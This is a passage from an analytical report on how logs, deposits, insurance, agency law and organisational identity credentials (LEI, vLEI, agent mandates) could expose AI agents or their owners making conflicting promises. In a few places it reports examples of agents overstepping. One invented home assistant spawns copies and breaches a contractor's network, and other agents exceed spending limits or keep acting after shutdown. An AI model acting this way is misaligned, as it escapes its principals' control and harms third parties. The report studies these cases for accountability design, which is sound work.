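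The log shows two ordinary bookings from two hotels, so it doesn't prove a conflict. Denying B2 extra votes, reputation or credit would limit what the owner gains from that identity elsewhere, but the airlines still couldn't show that one party signed both promises.

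## Can deposits or records of the promised asset do the work of identity?

The airlines might not need to know who signed both promises if the second promise were unprofitable. A log could require a deposit for every key, so that a cheat loses money even if nobody identifies them. Or it could keep its records by room instead of by hotel, so that a second promise of the same room conflicts with the first, whoever signs it. But a deposit stops promise splitting only if sellers forfeit it when they fail to deliver, and records by room work only for things that can be listed individually.

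### Deposits that equivocation unlocks

Ruffing, Kate and Schröder (2015), in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!*, designed a Bitcoin deposit that a party loses if it equivocates, even if nobody knows who it is. The party attaches what they call an accountable assertion to each of its statements. Anyone who has two conflicting statements and their assertions can extract the private key that protects the money.

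Suppose a hotel's owner, B, locks up a deposit until a date $T$. Before $T$, a withdrawal needs signatures from both B and a beneficiary, such as an airline association. After $T$, B can withdraw alone. With every promise, B sends an assertion that ties a statement to a context under B's public key. The context might be "room 12 on 3 June" and the statement "promised to airline A". The airlines check each assertion and pass it on to the beneficiary.

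As long as B makes only one assertion in each context, the private key stays secret and B recovers the deposit after $T$. If B also asserts "promised to airline C" in the same context, anyone with both assertions can calculate B's private key. The beneficiary can then supply both signatures and take the deposit.

The calculation is short. B's private key is a number $\alpha$, and the public key is $X = g^\alpha$, where $g$ is a public constant. With numbers as large as Bitcoin's, nobody can feasibly work back from $X$ to $\alpha$. In the simplest version, which allows only one context, B publishes a target value in advance. To assert a statement, which a hash function turns into a number $x$, B has to find a number $r$ for which

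$$g^x X^r = g^{\,x+\alpha r}$$

equals the target. Only someone who knows $\alpha$ can do this. If two statements $x_0$ and $x_1$ reach the same target, then $x_0 + \alpha r_0 = x_1 + \alpha r_1$, and so

$$\alpha = \frac{x_0 - x_1}{r_1 - r_0}.$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be 7 and the target $g^{50}$. The statement 8 needs $r = 6$, because $8 + 7 \times 6 = 50$, and the statement 15 needs $r = 5$. Readers never see the 50, so one statement doesn't tell them $\alpha$. From both, they can compute $\alpha = (8-15)/(5-6) = 7$. The real arithmetic is modulo a large prime. In the full version, a tree of such targets gives B a practically unlimited number of contexts under one public key. An assertion is about 4 kilobytes and took about 9 milliseconds to make on the test computer.

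Ruffing and colleagues note that blockchains with more flexible programs don't need this mathematics. On those blockchains, a program can hold the deposit and release it when someone presents two conflicting signatures.

A penalty after the fact is useful when people can't check a shared record before they accept a promise. Ruffing and colleagues give the example of a bus company whose buses are mostly offline. A passenger with a prepaid balance could spend the same money on two buses, and the company would notice only when it compared the buses' records at night. With assertions, it could then take the passenger's whole balance and a penalty of at least the price of a day ticket.

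The deposit must still be locked when someone discovers the conflict, which may be months after the sale. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) argues that even blockchain validators, computers that put down deposits to approve transactions, could coordinate to equivocate without losing their money. The beneficiary must also be independent of B. If keys are free, B could name another of its own keys as beneficiary and pay the penalty to itself.

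### Why a second key escapes the penalty

Suppose B's owner promises room 12 to airline A under key B1 and to airline C under key B2, with a deposit behind each. Even if both assertions name the same context, readers can't use the formula to find either private key. That takes two equations from statements under the same public key, and the owner has given them only one for each key. The owner therefore gets both deposits back at $T$.

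It would be wrong to confiscate them automatically, because B2 might belong to a stranger.

Larger deposits don't help either. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of AI agents, sizes deposits by the gain from cheating. Its reasoning amounts to requiring a deposit $D$ with

$$P \, s \, D > G,$$

where $G$ is the gain, $P$ the probability of detection and $s$ the share of the deposit that a detected cheat loses. With $P = 0.805$ and $s = 0.33$, the deposit has to be about 3.8 times the gain. If the offence is equivocation under one key, a party that splits its promises reduces $P$ to zero, and no deposit is large enough. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a similar result about operators who insure one AI model and run a less reliable one. If the insurer can't detect the switch, no finite penalty will deter it.

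*AgentCity* also sets a deposit for each new identity at 10 per cent of the job's value, so ten false identities would lock up the full value. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions deposits as a possible basis for treating agents as distinct. But several deposits don't prove that several people made them. An owner who avoids detection also gets all the money back.

### One item and five buyers

An invented example shows how much depends on why a seller loses a deposit. A seller promises one item to five buyers at 100 each, using a different key for each promise. All five pay in advance, but only one gets the item, so the seller takes in 500 instead of 100. Suppose each deposit is locked for a month and could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year. The table shows what the seller keeps, ignoring the cost of the item.

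| Charge for each key | Five promises under five keys | One honest promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 |
| Non-refundable fee of 50 | 250 | 50 |
| Non-refundable fee of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Deposit of 200, forfeited for proven equivocation | 496 | 99 |
| Deposit of 200, forfeited for non-delivery | −304 | 99 |

A fee deters the seller only if it is at least 100, the price of one promise, because each extra key brings in that much. An honest seller with a single item would then earn nothing. Honest sellers with more items could spread the fee over many sales, but cheats could do the same. A cheat with twenty items could promise all twenty under every key, so the fee would have to be at least 2,000. A flat fee also weighs more on poor participants than on rich ones.

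Fees also give whoever collects them a reason to ban people, because those people then have to pay again. Bitcoin Wiki's *Fidelity bonds* describes how to avoid this by having the owner of a new identity provably destroy some money or give it to the miners who maintain the blockchain.

The deposit against equivocation costs the seller only about 4 in lost interest, because no key signs conflicting promises. Even a seller who used one key for all five promises would come out ahead, losing 200 but gaining 400 from the four false promises.

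The deposit against non-delivery works no matter who holds the keys. The seller loses 200 for each of the four buyers who don't get the item, twice what each promise brought in. Nobody has to compare the promises or discover that they concern the same item. But the deposit has to grow with the number of outstanding promises. If each promise has its own deposit, the seller gains nothing by using five keys instead of one. If a single deposit of 200 covered all five promises under one key, the seller would keep 300 of the 500 collected.

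### Who decides whether the seller delivered?

A buyer who would receive the 200 has a reason to falsely claim that the item never arrived, so someone has to judge the claim. Two proposals from 2026 show how far software can judge such claims.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a company puts money behind promises about its AI agent, such as that the agent will email only people on a given list. The agent's software records each action. A customer who notices a violation puts down a small bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier runs a fixed test on the record. If the company doesn't supply the record within three days, the customer wins. In tests on three standard sets of agent tasks, the system detected 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained violations, or 79.8 per cent when the agents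 kept better records. It also flagged about 7 per cent of the runs without violations.

Such a record covers only what the agent did, so it can show that a hotel's agent confirmed a booking but not that the guest got a bed.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts claims by the quality of their evidence. It covers damage that can be limited in advance, such as an agent deleting too much from a database, and excludes harm that can't, such as leaked data. If receipts signed by an outside service provider settle the amount, the smart contract pays from the operator's deposit unless somebody objects within a set period. The operator can't block the payment by refusing to cooperate. Claims with weaker evidence, including receipts signed only by the agent's own software, go to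 an arbitrator. In a simulation, losses rose about fivefold when some claims were inflated and nobody challenged them.

A dispute about forty hotel rooms would probably go to the arbitrator, since the hotel and the airline both have reasons to lie. The arbitrator is also an authority, but only has to find out whether the guests had rooms, not who owns the hotel's cryptographic keys.

Overselling makes a deposit especially hard to size because all the claims arrive together. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a deposit of ten times the largest single payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. A hotel that sold the same rooms to sixteen airlines would face fifteen claims on the same evening.

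Sellers can also pose as buyers. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a company could deliberately break a promise to itself and collect the deposit before its real customers file claims. They point out that everyone would see the empty deposit and the company would lose its reputation. But a company that can return under a new key doesn't need its old reputation. Setting aside a separate sum for each buyer would be safer, because a sham buyer could then take only the money behind the sham purchase.

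### Insurers instead of deposits

An insurer could provide the money for sellers who don't have it. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that the insurer lock up a deposit on an agent's behalf, charge it a premium and inspect its private records. The agent may also put down a smaller deposit of its own, $S_A$, which the insurer keeps if the agent misbehaves. In their model, which assumes a verifier who never makes mistakes, the agent stays honest if

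$$S_A + V_{\text{future}} > G,$$

where $G$ is the gain from cheating and $V_{\text{future}}$ is the value of the agent's future business.

Suppose a seller could gain 100 by breaking a promise, has deposited 20 and expects future business worth 150. Cheating would cost 170, so the seller stays honest. If the seller could get the same business and insurance under a new key, cheating would cost only the 20 deposit. Hu and Chen link the insurer's deposit to the agent's identity, and they list owners with many identities as an unsolved problem.

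Chen shows how an operator could use several identities to avoid an insurer's charges. In one example, a company's agents issue refunds, and the insurance contract charges nothing for the first $100 in each session and half of anything above that. The company could split $1,000 in refunds evenly across ten sessions or proxy agents and pay nothing. If the contract instead charges half of the total refunds, the company pays $500 however it splits them. But Chen's proof assumes that the company can't keep refunds out of the total by creating proxy agents or using related firms. The insurer therefore has to know which agents have a common owner.

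Insurers have a good reason to identify the principal behind a seller, because if that seller insures five promises of one item with five insurers, four of them will have to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes choosing responsible clients and rejecting reckless ones as a core skill of insurers, and warns that insurers who choose badly end up with the high-risk clients. Insurance therefore still depends on identifying principals, but it gives that work to a firm that loses money if it does it badly, which may well be better than leaving it to each customer.

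### What locked money costs honest sellers

Deposits against non-delivery can tie up a lot of money. In the sample contracts by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an operator locks up $10,000 to back payouts of at most $1,000. When failures were independent, raising the deposit above one maximum payout did not reduce losses further. As the deposit rose over the range they tested, the share of the locked money in use fell from 67 to 3 per cent, with the rest held in case everything failed at once.

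An honest hotel might make a profit of 5 per cent on its bookings and have to lock up the full price of each as a deposit for three months. If it borrows the money at 12 per cent a year, the deposit costs 3 per cent of the price, more than half its profit. A large chain that borrows at 4 per cent pays only 1 per cent. Bitcoin Wiki points out that investors who plan to keep their bitcoins for years anyway can lock them up for almost nothing. Deposits may therefore cost a wealthy cheat less than they cost an honest beginner.

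Insurance could reduce the cost by letting many sellers share one pool of money, but the size of the savings is unclear. Hu and Chen's model requires the insurer to lock up at least the full amount of the loss, and Hua and colleagues did not evaluate how efficiently their system uses capital.

Buyers could instead pay a neutral party, who passes the money on after delivery. In the five-buyer example, the seller would receive 100 and gain nothing from the other four promises. The seller needs no deposit but gets no advance payments, and someone still has to judge delivery. A refund also does not compensate an airline for passengers who spend the night at the airport.

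### Recording the room instead of the hotel

For some promises, a log could prevent the conflict and make compensation unnecessary. Alimoğlu's registry of AI workflows accepts one entry per recorder for each job, so an owner with two keys can enter the same job twice. A registry indexed by asset would accept only one entry per item, no matter who submits it. If the hotel's owner had already promised room 12 under B1, the registry would reject a second promise of the room under B2.

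Bitcoin handles payments this way. A dishonest owner can sign the same coins over to several people, but as Ruffing and colleagues explain, the network eventually confirms only one of the transactions. The recipient doesn't need to know who the payer is or how many addresses the payer has. But the recipient does need to be online and wait, usually for tens of minutes, which is why Ruffing and colleagues turned to deposits for the buses.

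Coins suit this method because they exist only in the record, and the network's rules determine how many there are. A hotel room exists outside the record, so the hotel could list it twice, as "room 12" and "the garden suite", and sell both listings. A stranger could also list the room and sell it before the hotel does. Someone trustworthy has to confirm that each listing matches a different real room and that the seller has the right to sell it. An inspector can do much of this by counting rooms, which is easier than finding out who owns a cryptographic key.

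Many promises concern things an inspector couldn't count. A consulting firm may promise two clients its best efforts in March, but effort doesn't come in units, so neither promise uses up an entry in a record that the other needs. Even when a company promises units of capacity, the total may be uncertain. A cloud company's supply of computing power next year depends on what it builds, and the company could easily list more than it will have.

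Promises of exclusivity are even harder to handle. Suppose a manufacturer promises a distributor that it will supply nobody else in Norway, then sells to a rival under a second key. The two distributors buy different crates, so the log entries don't conflict. If the log listed the sole right to sell in Norway as an item, the manufacturer couldn't grant that right twice, but it could still supply the rival without granting any right.

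Promises about future conduct have the same weakness. A company may promise a partner not to bid against it at an auction. If someone then bids using an unknown key, the record of the item for sale will show the bid and the price, but the bid breaks the promise only if the bidder is acting for the company.

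## When does a sub-agent's promise count as its principal's?

To check a promise of exclusivity, a log has to compare everything that one party has promised, so its designers must decide what counts as one party. A company may act through several departments, dozens of AI agents and hundreds of keys, and may belong to a group of companies. If the log checks each key separately, it will miss real conflicts, but if it compares promises across a whole group, it may flag companies that have done nothing wrong.

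### Three suppliers with the same promise

Suppose three purchasing agents for a pump manufacturer negotiate with different suppliers for next year's bearings. Each gets a lower price by promising that the manufacturer will buy bearings from nobody else. Agent 1 promises this to Ash, Agent 2 to Birch and Agent 3 to Cedar, and each signs with its own key.

Agents 1 and 2 run on the purchasing system at the main factory, while Agent 3 runs on a separate system at another site. One employee set up Agents 1 and 3, and a colleague set up Agent 2. The manufacturer also owns a subsidiary, a separate company whose agent has promised that the subsidiary will buy only from a fourth supplier, Dogwood.

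| Level of comparison | Promises the log compares | Conflicts it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Each one alone | None |
| Agent | Each one alone | None |
| Deployment (one installation of the software) | Ash and Birch | Ash with Birch |
| User (the employee who set up the agent) | Ash and Cedar | Ash with Cedar |
| Legal entity | Ash, Birch and Cedar | All three pairs |
| Corporate group | All four | All six pairs, three of them false |

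The levels are not nested, so a log that switched from comparing deployments to comparing users would find the conflict between Ash and Cedar but no longer find the one between Ash and Birch. Here the legal entity is the right level, because each agent made a promise about what the manufacturer would buy. If the parent had promised Ash that its whole group would buy nowhere else, the subsidiary's deal with Dogwood would break that promise, and the group would be the right level. The log therefore needs to record whose conduct each promise covers.

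Technical identifiers often identify something other than the principal. *AI Identity* separates four things that people call an agent's identity. A model's identity is its trained weights, which many companies may use. An agent's identity comes from its configuration, such as its instructions and tools. A workload is one running copy, and the same configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A delegated identity records the principal on whose behalf the software acts, so it is the only one of the four that shows who made a promise. A log that grouped promises by model would combine the promises of every company that used the same model.

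### What the law attributes to the manufacturer

Agency law developed for people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, defines two relevant kinds of authority. Agents have actual authority to make a promise if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants them to make it. They have apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that they may make it.

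Suppose the manufacturer tells Birch that its purchasing manager handles all bearing contracts, but privately forbids the manager to promise exclusivity. If the manager does so anyway, Birch can probably hold the manufacturer to the promise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 2011 US ruling that outsiders generally need not investigate an agent's authority unless something should make them suspicious. So a secret limit would rarely excuse the manufacturer if the log shows that the manager's promise conflicts with another.

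Software fits this scheme awkwardly because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, partly fills this gap. It allows programs to form a contract with each other even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, so the manufacturer could not escape its promise to Cedar merely by showing that no employee had read it.

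Section 14 leaves open whose contract it is. Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a court may consider any evidence of this, including how reliable a security procedure was. A signature would be good evidence if only the manufacturer's system could use the key, but it would prove little if the key were unknown.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries may enact. It lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person cannot disown the action just because it was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the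 other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, a supplier could struggle to enforce an order at a thousand times the usual price.

Members of a log could use the provision on agreed procedures to agree that any promise signed with a registered key counts as a promise by the company that registered the key. They would then not need to argue with each other about which sub-agent had signed.

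A principal can also be bound without appearing in the log. Suppose Cedar deals with a purchasing firm that signs in its own name and never mentions the manufacturer, its undisclosed principal. Under the US rules, if the firm had actual authority, both the firm and the manufacturer are normally parties to the contract. Apparent authority would not help Cedar, which cannot have relied on anything said by a manufacturer it has never heard of. The manufacturer has then legally promised exclusivity to both Ash and Cedar, but the log shows promises by two unrelated companies.

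Companies in a group, by contrast, usually answer only for themselves. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Burnet v. Clark* (1932) that a corporation and its stockholders "are generally to be treated as separate entities", and in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) it applied the same principle to parents and subsidiaries. The subsidiary may therefore buy from Dogwood regardless of what its parent has promised Ash, although the parent may owe Ash damages if it promised to make its subsidiaries comply. Whether a group counts as one party can also depend on the area of law. European competition law often treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and regulators can fine the parent for what a subsidiary did.

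### Was the acceptance authorised?

A court with all the facts could usually decide whose promise it was, but a log may not contain those facts. *From Conversations to Commitments* points out that a signature identifies the account whose key signed a record, but does not establish that the account's holder may bind an organisation. It also doesn't show which terms the organisation approved. If a supplier revises its offer after the buyer's compliance check, the supplier may hold a genuine certificate of compliance for the old offer and a genuine acceptance of the new one.

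The study's prototype shows how a message can carry an agent's signature without the agent's authority. A component called the bridge holds the login credentials of several agents and publishes messages for them. Before publishing under an agent's name, the bridge checks that it has a session for that name, but not that the caller is allowed to use it. If an agent's credentials are unavailable, the bridge can publish the reply from its own account. A log that took entries from this bridge could therefore record a promise under the wrong agent's name, or collect several agents' promises under the bridge's name. The designers consider neither behaviour good enough for commercial commitments.

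One proposed gateway would use the caller's credentials to determine which identity the caller may use, and refuse requests made under any other. For each acceptance, the gateway would keep an authority receipt that links a fingerprint of the action to the delegation behind it, the delegation's status at that moment and the version of the company's policy in force. The acceptance would also refer to the exact text of the offer. With these records, Birch could show that the manufacturer's own system had approved a promise of exclusivity on those terms.

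The designers have specified this gateway but not built it, and a company that controls its own gateway could still sign false statements. This matters less for an equivocation log, because if the manufacturer's gateway issues receipts for three exclusive deals, all three count against the manufacturer, whether or not it meant to honour any of them. The receipts fail to expose the conflict only when a promise bypasses the gateway or comes from a company that nobody connects with the manufacturer.

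### Principals lost along the way

The connection between a promise and its principal is easy to lose when authority passes through several agents. Suppose the manufacturer hires a procurement firm, whose agent engages a negotiating agent from a third company, which signs the deal with Cedar. The manufacturer may be legally bound, but Cedar sees only the negotiating agent's key.

According to *AI Identity*, the usual standard for letting one program act on someone's behalf, OAuth 2.0, handles a single delegation well. An extension lets the credential name both the user and the agent acting for them. Longer chains of delegation remain hard to verify. Even if Cedar received the whole chain, it might not be able to check that no agent had passed on more authority than it had. The services that receive these credentials share no vocabulary for comparing permissions, so one company's permission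 to "negotiate supply" may or may not include the power to promise exclusivity.

An agent in the chain may also present another agent's identity. If the credential isn't tied to a particular running copy of the agent, the recipient can't tell the rightful holder from an impostor with a duplicate credential.

Companies often lack the necessary records themselves. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared access keys. Only 24.4 per cent reported full visibility into communication between agents. These figures are self-reported, and many organisations may know less about their agents than they think.

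Reid and colleagues describe three ways an organisation can identify the agent at fault and still not find the person responsible. The agent may have used an account that several people share, it may serve many people without recording which one set each task, or nobody may have linked it to an owner. Existing standards can fix all three problems inside one organisation. When agents from different companies interact, each company's records stay within that company unless the companies agree on a shared identity system and log. Reid and colleagues suggest that every participant also sign the record of what its own agents did, although a signature doesn't prove that the record is true.

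### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution to these problems. They begin with an invented case in which a home assistant offers to speed up its owner's internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent named in the logs.

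Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for such cases. Thin identity ties every action to a human principal who may have to answer for it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another by sorting copies, models and sub-agents into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

They think thin identity is insufficient because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee murdered people, punishing only Walmart would do nothing to deter the employee, who could most easily have prevented the killings. They think the same will be true of AI agents, which already pursue goals and adjust to obstacles. The argument requires only that agents change their behaviour when a penalty would make their goals harder to achieve, which they could do without being conscious.

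A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. But if the twins are equally content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna would gladly confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own money before a court could seize it. The law should therefore count the twins as one agent if they are devoted to each other in this way, and as two if they are indifferent.

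Like the devoted twins, an owner who splits promises between two keys doesn't care which one gets the blame, as long as the owner can keep trading with the other. Under the thick identity standard, a log should treat the two keys as one party.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to supply both kinds of identity. An A-corp is a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AI in charge would hold a master key and issue limited credentials to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would record the A-corp's owners, its keys and the limits on each agent's authority, so a supplier could check a credential in milliseconds.

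Every action with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's. The A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its powers, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent as separate from it. An action beyond the limits in the registry would fail the supplier's check, much like a card payment over the cardholder's limit.

The registered owners provide thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and in this scheme the A-corp holds both. The AI in charge therefore has reason to share control only with systems whose goals it trusts, and to give others narrow permissions. If it chooses badly, the other systems may spend the A-corp's assets on their own goals or expose it to lawsuits. A-corps that make such mistakes run out of money, while better-organised ones survive. No regulator would have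 to inspect the AIs' goals or count how many AIs were involved.

Nobody has tried this yet, and an AI may be poor at judging what other systems want. Arbel and colleagues accept that AIs will make these mistakes and rely on competition to remove the A-corps that make them. That could take a long time, and customers would bear some of the losses in the meantime.

A single A-corp would work well for the pump manufacturer because all three agents' credentials would lead back to it. Anyone who compared the contracts with Ash, Birch and Cedar would see that one legal person had made incompatible promises. But the registry's limits would not have prevented the conflict, because they cover things like amounts, goods, markets and dates, and each promise could be within its own agent's limits.

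If the same owner instead sets up three A-corps and makes one promise through each, the log shows three legal persons with one supplier apiece. Arbel and colleagues would require owners to identify themselves when they form an A-corp and to record changes of ownership publicly. But they also write that the credential need not ordinarily reveal the owner to a trading partner. They compare it to a card payment, where the shop checks the card and only the bank knows the customer. If anyone can search the registry by owner, an auditor can group the three A-corps and compare their promises. If only investigators can search it that way, somebody first needs a reason to suspect the A-corps, and the log doesn't provide one.

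In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues address the worry that AIs will create large numbers of A-corps. They answer that each one costs money to register and fund, and that having many would make business harder. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. This is a fair answer to the worry about large numbers, but a party that splits conflicting promises between A-corps needs only two, and the second may be no harder to obtain than a second shell company.

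Self-interest also gives an AI good reason to keep rival goals out of its A-corp, but no reason to pursue one goal through only one A-corp. The devoted twins could run one each. Limited liability, which Arbel and colleagues favour as the default, makes splitting more attractive, because a customer who wins a claim against one A-corp can't normally collect from the other. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners personally liable for using the corporate form to hide fraud, and they want courts to be strict because new entities are so easy to create. But a cheated supplier could ask a court to do this only after discovering who the owner was and what the other A-corp had promised.

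### When a log merges strangers

An auditor who treats all agents with the same operator as one party, to avoid missing hidden connections, can find conflicts where none exist. Suppose a broker's agents buy parts for 40 unrelated manufacturers, and each manufacturer promises exclusivity to a different supplier. An auditor comparing these promises by operator would find 780 conflicting pairs, all of them false. If one manufacturer then also promised exclusivity to a 41st supplier, the auditor would find 820 conflicting pairs, of which one would be real.

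The broker is the operator, but the promises belong to its clients. A log can be used to distinguish the clients only if the broker records which client is behind each promise. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, and that omission would be especially harmful here. If departments of one company share a key, the log at least attributes their promises to the right legal entity, but if a platform gives all its customers' agents the same key, the log attributes the promises of unrelated companies to one party.

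Courts occasionally accept a false merger. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support, which ensured that the father paid but made his brother pay too. A log that merged everyone on a platform would similarly hold hundreds of innocent companies responsible for what another company did.

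A hidden connection is also weak evidence of dishonesty. *From Conversations to Commitments* gives a participant one identity for private records and another for public ones. Only the private record links the two, so that competitors can't reconstruct a company's plans from its public requests. A broker may have similar reasons to keep its client list secret. These precautions look much the same as promise splitting to an outsider.

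### Conflicts that nobody intended

Even when a log has correctly identified the party, the conflict may be an accident. The manufacturer's three agents may not have known about one another, or they may have used the same word differently. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies' systems can attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline" or "authorised", even when they share a message format. Similarly, an agent might use "exclusive" to mean one size of bearing while the supplier takes it to mean all sizes.

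Agents can also exceed their authority without anyone intending it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has no way of knowing this, and the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

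A sub-agent may keep working after the company has shut down the agent that started it. If this happened to Agent 3, it could promise Cedar exclusivity weeks after the manufacturer had settled on Ash. An agent without permission to promise exclusivity might also ask one that has permission to make the promise, and the second agent might mistake the request for an approved instruction.

In each case the supplier would hold a genuine signature, and the company might well be bound. The log would correctly show that one party had made incompatible promises, but not that it had meant to deceive anyone, so a program that automatically seized a deposit would treat a software fault like fraud. Reid and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before transactions become final. During that time, the manufacturer could search the log for its own promises and withdraw two of the three before any supplier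 had turned away other customers.

A company can also prevent many of these accidents by making its agents reserve what they promise. In the design from *From Conversations to Commitments*, a buyer's gateway accepts an offer $o$ only if

$$C + \sum_{r \in R} E(r) + E(o) \le B,$$

where $B$ is the budget, $C$ the amount already committed, $R$ the set of outstanding reservations and $E$ the most that each deal could cost. With a budget of $100,000, commitments of $40,000 and reservations of $30,000, the gateway would refuse a new deal that could cost $35,000. It has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise two agents could both see the same $30,000 and both spend it.

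Exclusivity could work the same way. The gateway would keep one entry for the exclusive supplier of bearings. Once Agent 1 claimed it for Ash, Agents 2 and 3 would have to negotiate without offering exclusivity. This protects only a company that wants to keep its promises and sends all its agents through the gateway. But if a company with such a gateway still promised exclusivity to three suppliers, they would have good reason to doubt that the conflict was an accident.

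## What would it take to bind agents to accountable organisations?

The pump manufacturer promised exclusivity to Ash, Birch and Cedar under three keys, and a log can expose the conflict only if a reader can trace each key to the manufacturer. An identity binding is a verifiable link from an identifier to the principal who answers for what is done under it. This amounts to the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues describe. For an equivocation log, the principal should also be an accountable organisation, a legal entity that others can find, sue, fine or exclude for what its agents promise.

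To bind its agents, a company needs its own identifier, a key that provably belongs to it, and signed authority for every agent and sub-agent. Its trading partners must refuse keys without that authority. Readers must be able to search the log by company, and the company's record must survive a change of key. The penalty for a broken promise must also fall on the company. No single credential meets all these requirements, and a company that wants to make conflicting promises can exploit the absence of any one of them.

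### One code for each company

Company names are poor identifiers. Two unrelated firms in different countries may both trade as Northfield Pumps, and one of them may sign one contract as Northfield Pumps Limited and another as NPL. An auditor who searched by name could blame one firm for the other's promises and miss promises that a firm made under another name.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) solves this with a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, runs the system under a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. A company applies to an accredited LEI issuer, which checks the application against official records such as a company register and publishes the result for anyone to look up. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, notes in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*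 that regulatory reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions already uses the code.

The manufacturer's subsidiary would have a separate LEI, which suits the bearing contracts because they bind only the manufacturer itself.

### Proving who holds the key

Since LEIs are public, anyone can put the manufacturer's code on a promise. A rival could generate a key, claim to act for the manufacturer and log a second exclusive deal, which would make an honest company look like a cheat.

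The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, prevents this with signed credentials that a computer can check. They connect a company's code to a key, and the company to the people who may act for it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper, proposes a further credential for AI agents, the Agent Mandate Credential. The full chain would look like this:

| Record | Issuer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
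| LEI | An accredited LEI issuer | This code identifies this legal entity |
| Legal entity vLEI | A vLEI issuer that GLEIF has qualified | The holder of this key is the entity with that code |
| Official role credential | A qualified vLEI issuer, with the company's authorisation | This person is, for example, the chief financial officer |
| Agent Mandate Credential (proposed) | The officer | This agent's key may act for the company within stated limits |

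A supplier that receives a promise checks that the agent's key signed it, that the officer signed the mandate, and that a qualified issuer vouched for both the officer and the company. The supplier doesn't have to contact the manufacturer, but it does have to trust GLEIF and the issuers, which together are the kind of authority that Douceur thought a large network needs.

### Authority for agents and sub-agents

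A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named principal has authorised a given key to act for it within stated limits. Without such credentials, the manufacturer could let its agents sign with an officer's key, in which case nobody could tell their promises from the officer's, or with keys that no outsider could connect to the company.

An Agent Mandate Credential delegates authority to an agent. In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer issues one that lets a treasury agent exchange currencies up to a set amount during a set period. The agent sends its instruction to a payment company with the whole chain of credentials. Before paying, the company confirms that the chain is valid, that nobody has revoked the mandate and that the transaction is within the mandate's limits. Those limits can cover kinds of action and trading partners as well as amounts and dates.

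GLEIF leans towards creating the agent's identifier under the officer's, so that the two are connected from the start, rather than giving the agent a role in the company as if it were a member of staff. The identifier would stay the same when the company retrained or rebuilt the agent, and other records would track those changes.

Nobody has yet defined the proposed credential's fields or a standard way for payment companies to check it. GLEIF also leaves open whether an agent could issue a mandate to a sub-agent or whether each agent in a chain would need a separately issued credential. Its pilot concept for supplier payments avoids the question by excluding chains of agents.

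Having an officer approve each sub-agent and letting agents approve their own both have drawbacks. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for AI agents, argue that an identity system has to handle agents that split into copies, merge, or exist for only 20 milliseconds. No officer can approve a sub-agent in that time. Letting agents sign mandates for their own sub-agents is fast enough, but each step lengthens the chain that a supplier has to check and adds a key that a thief could misuse.

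A company can reduce the danger by deciding in advance how far its agents may delegate their authority. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment software. The scheme keeps a permanent record of the person who granted each agent its authority and whether the agent may pass it on. The record is evidence that someone granted the authority, but a trading partner still has to check whether it remains in force.

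### Partners who refuse unknown keys

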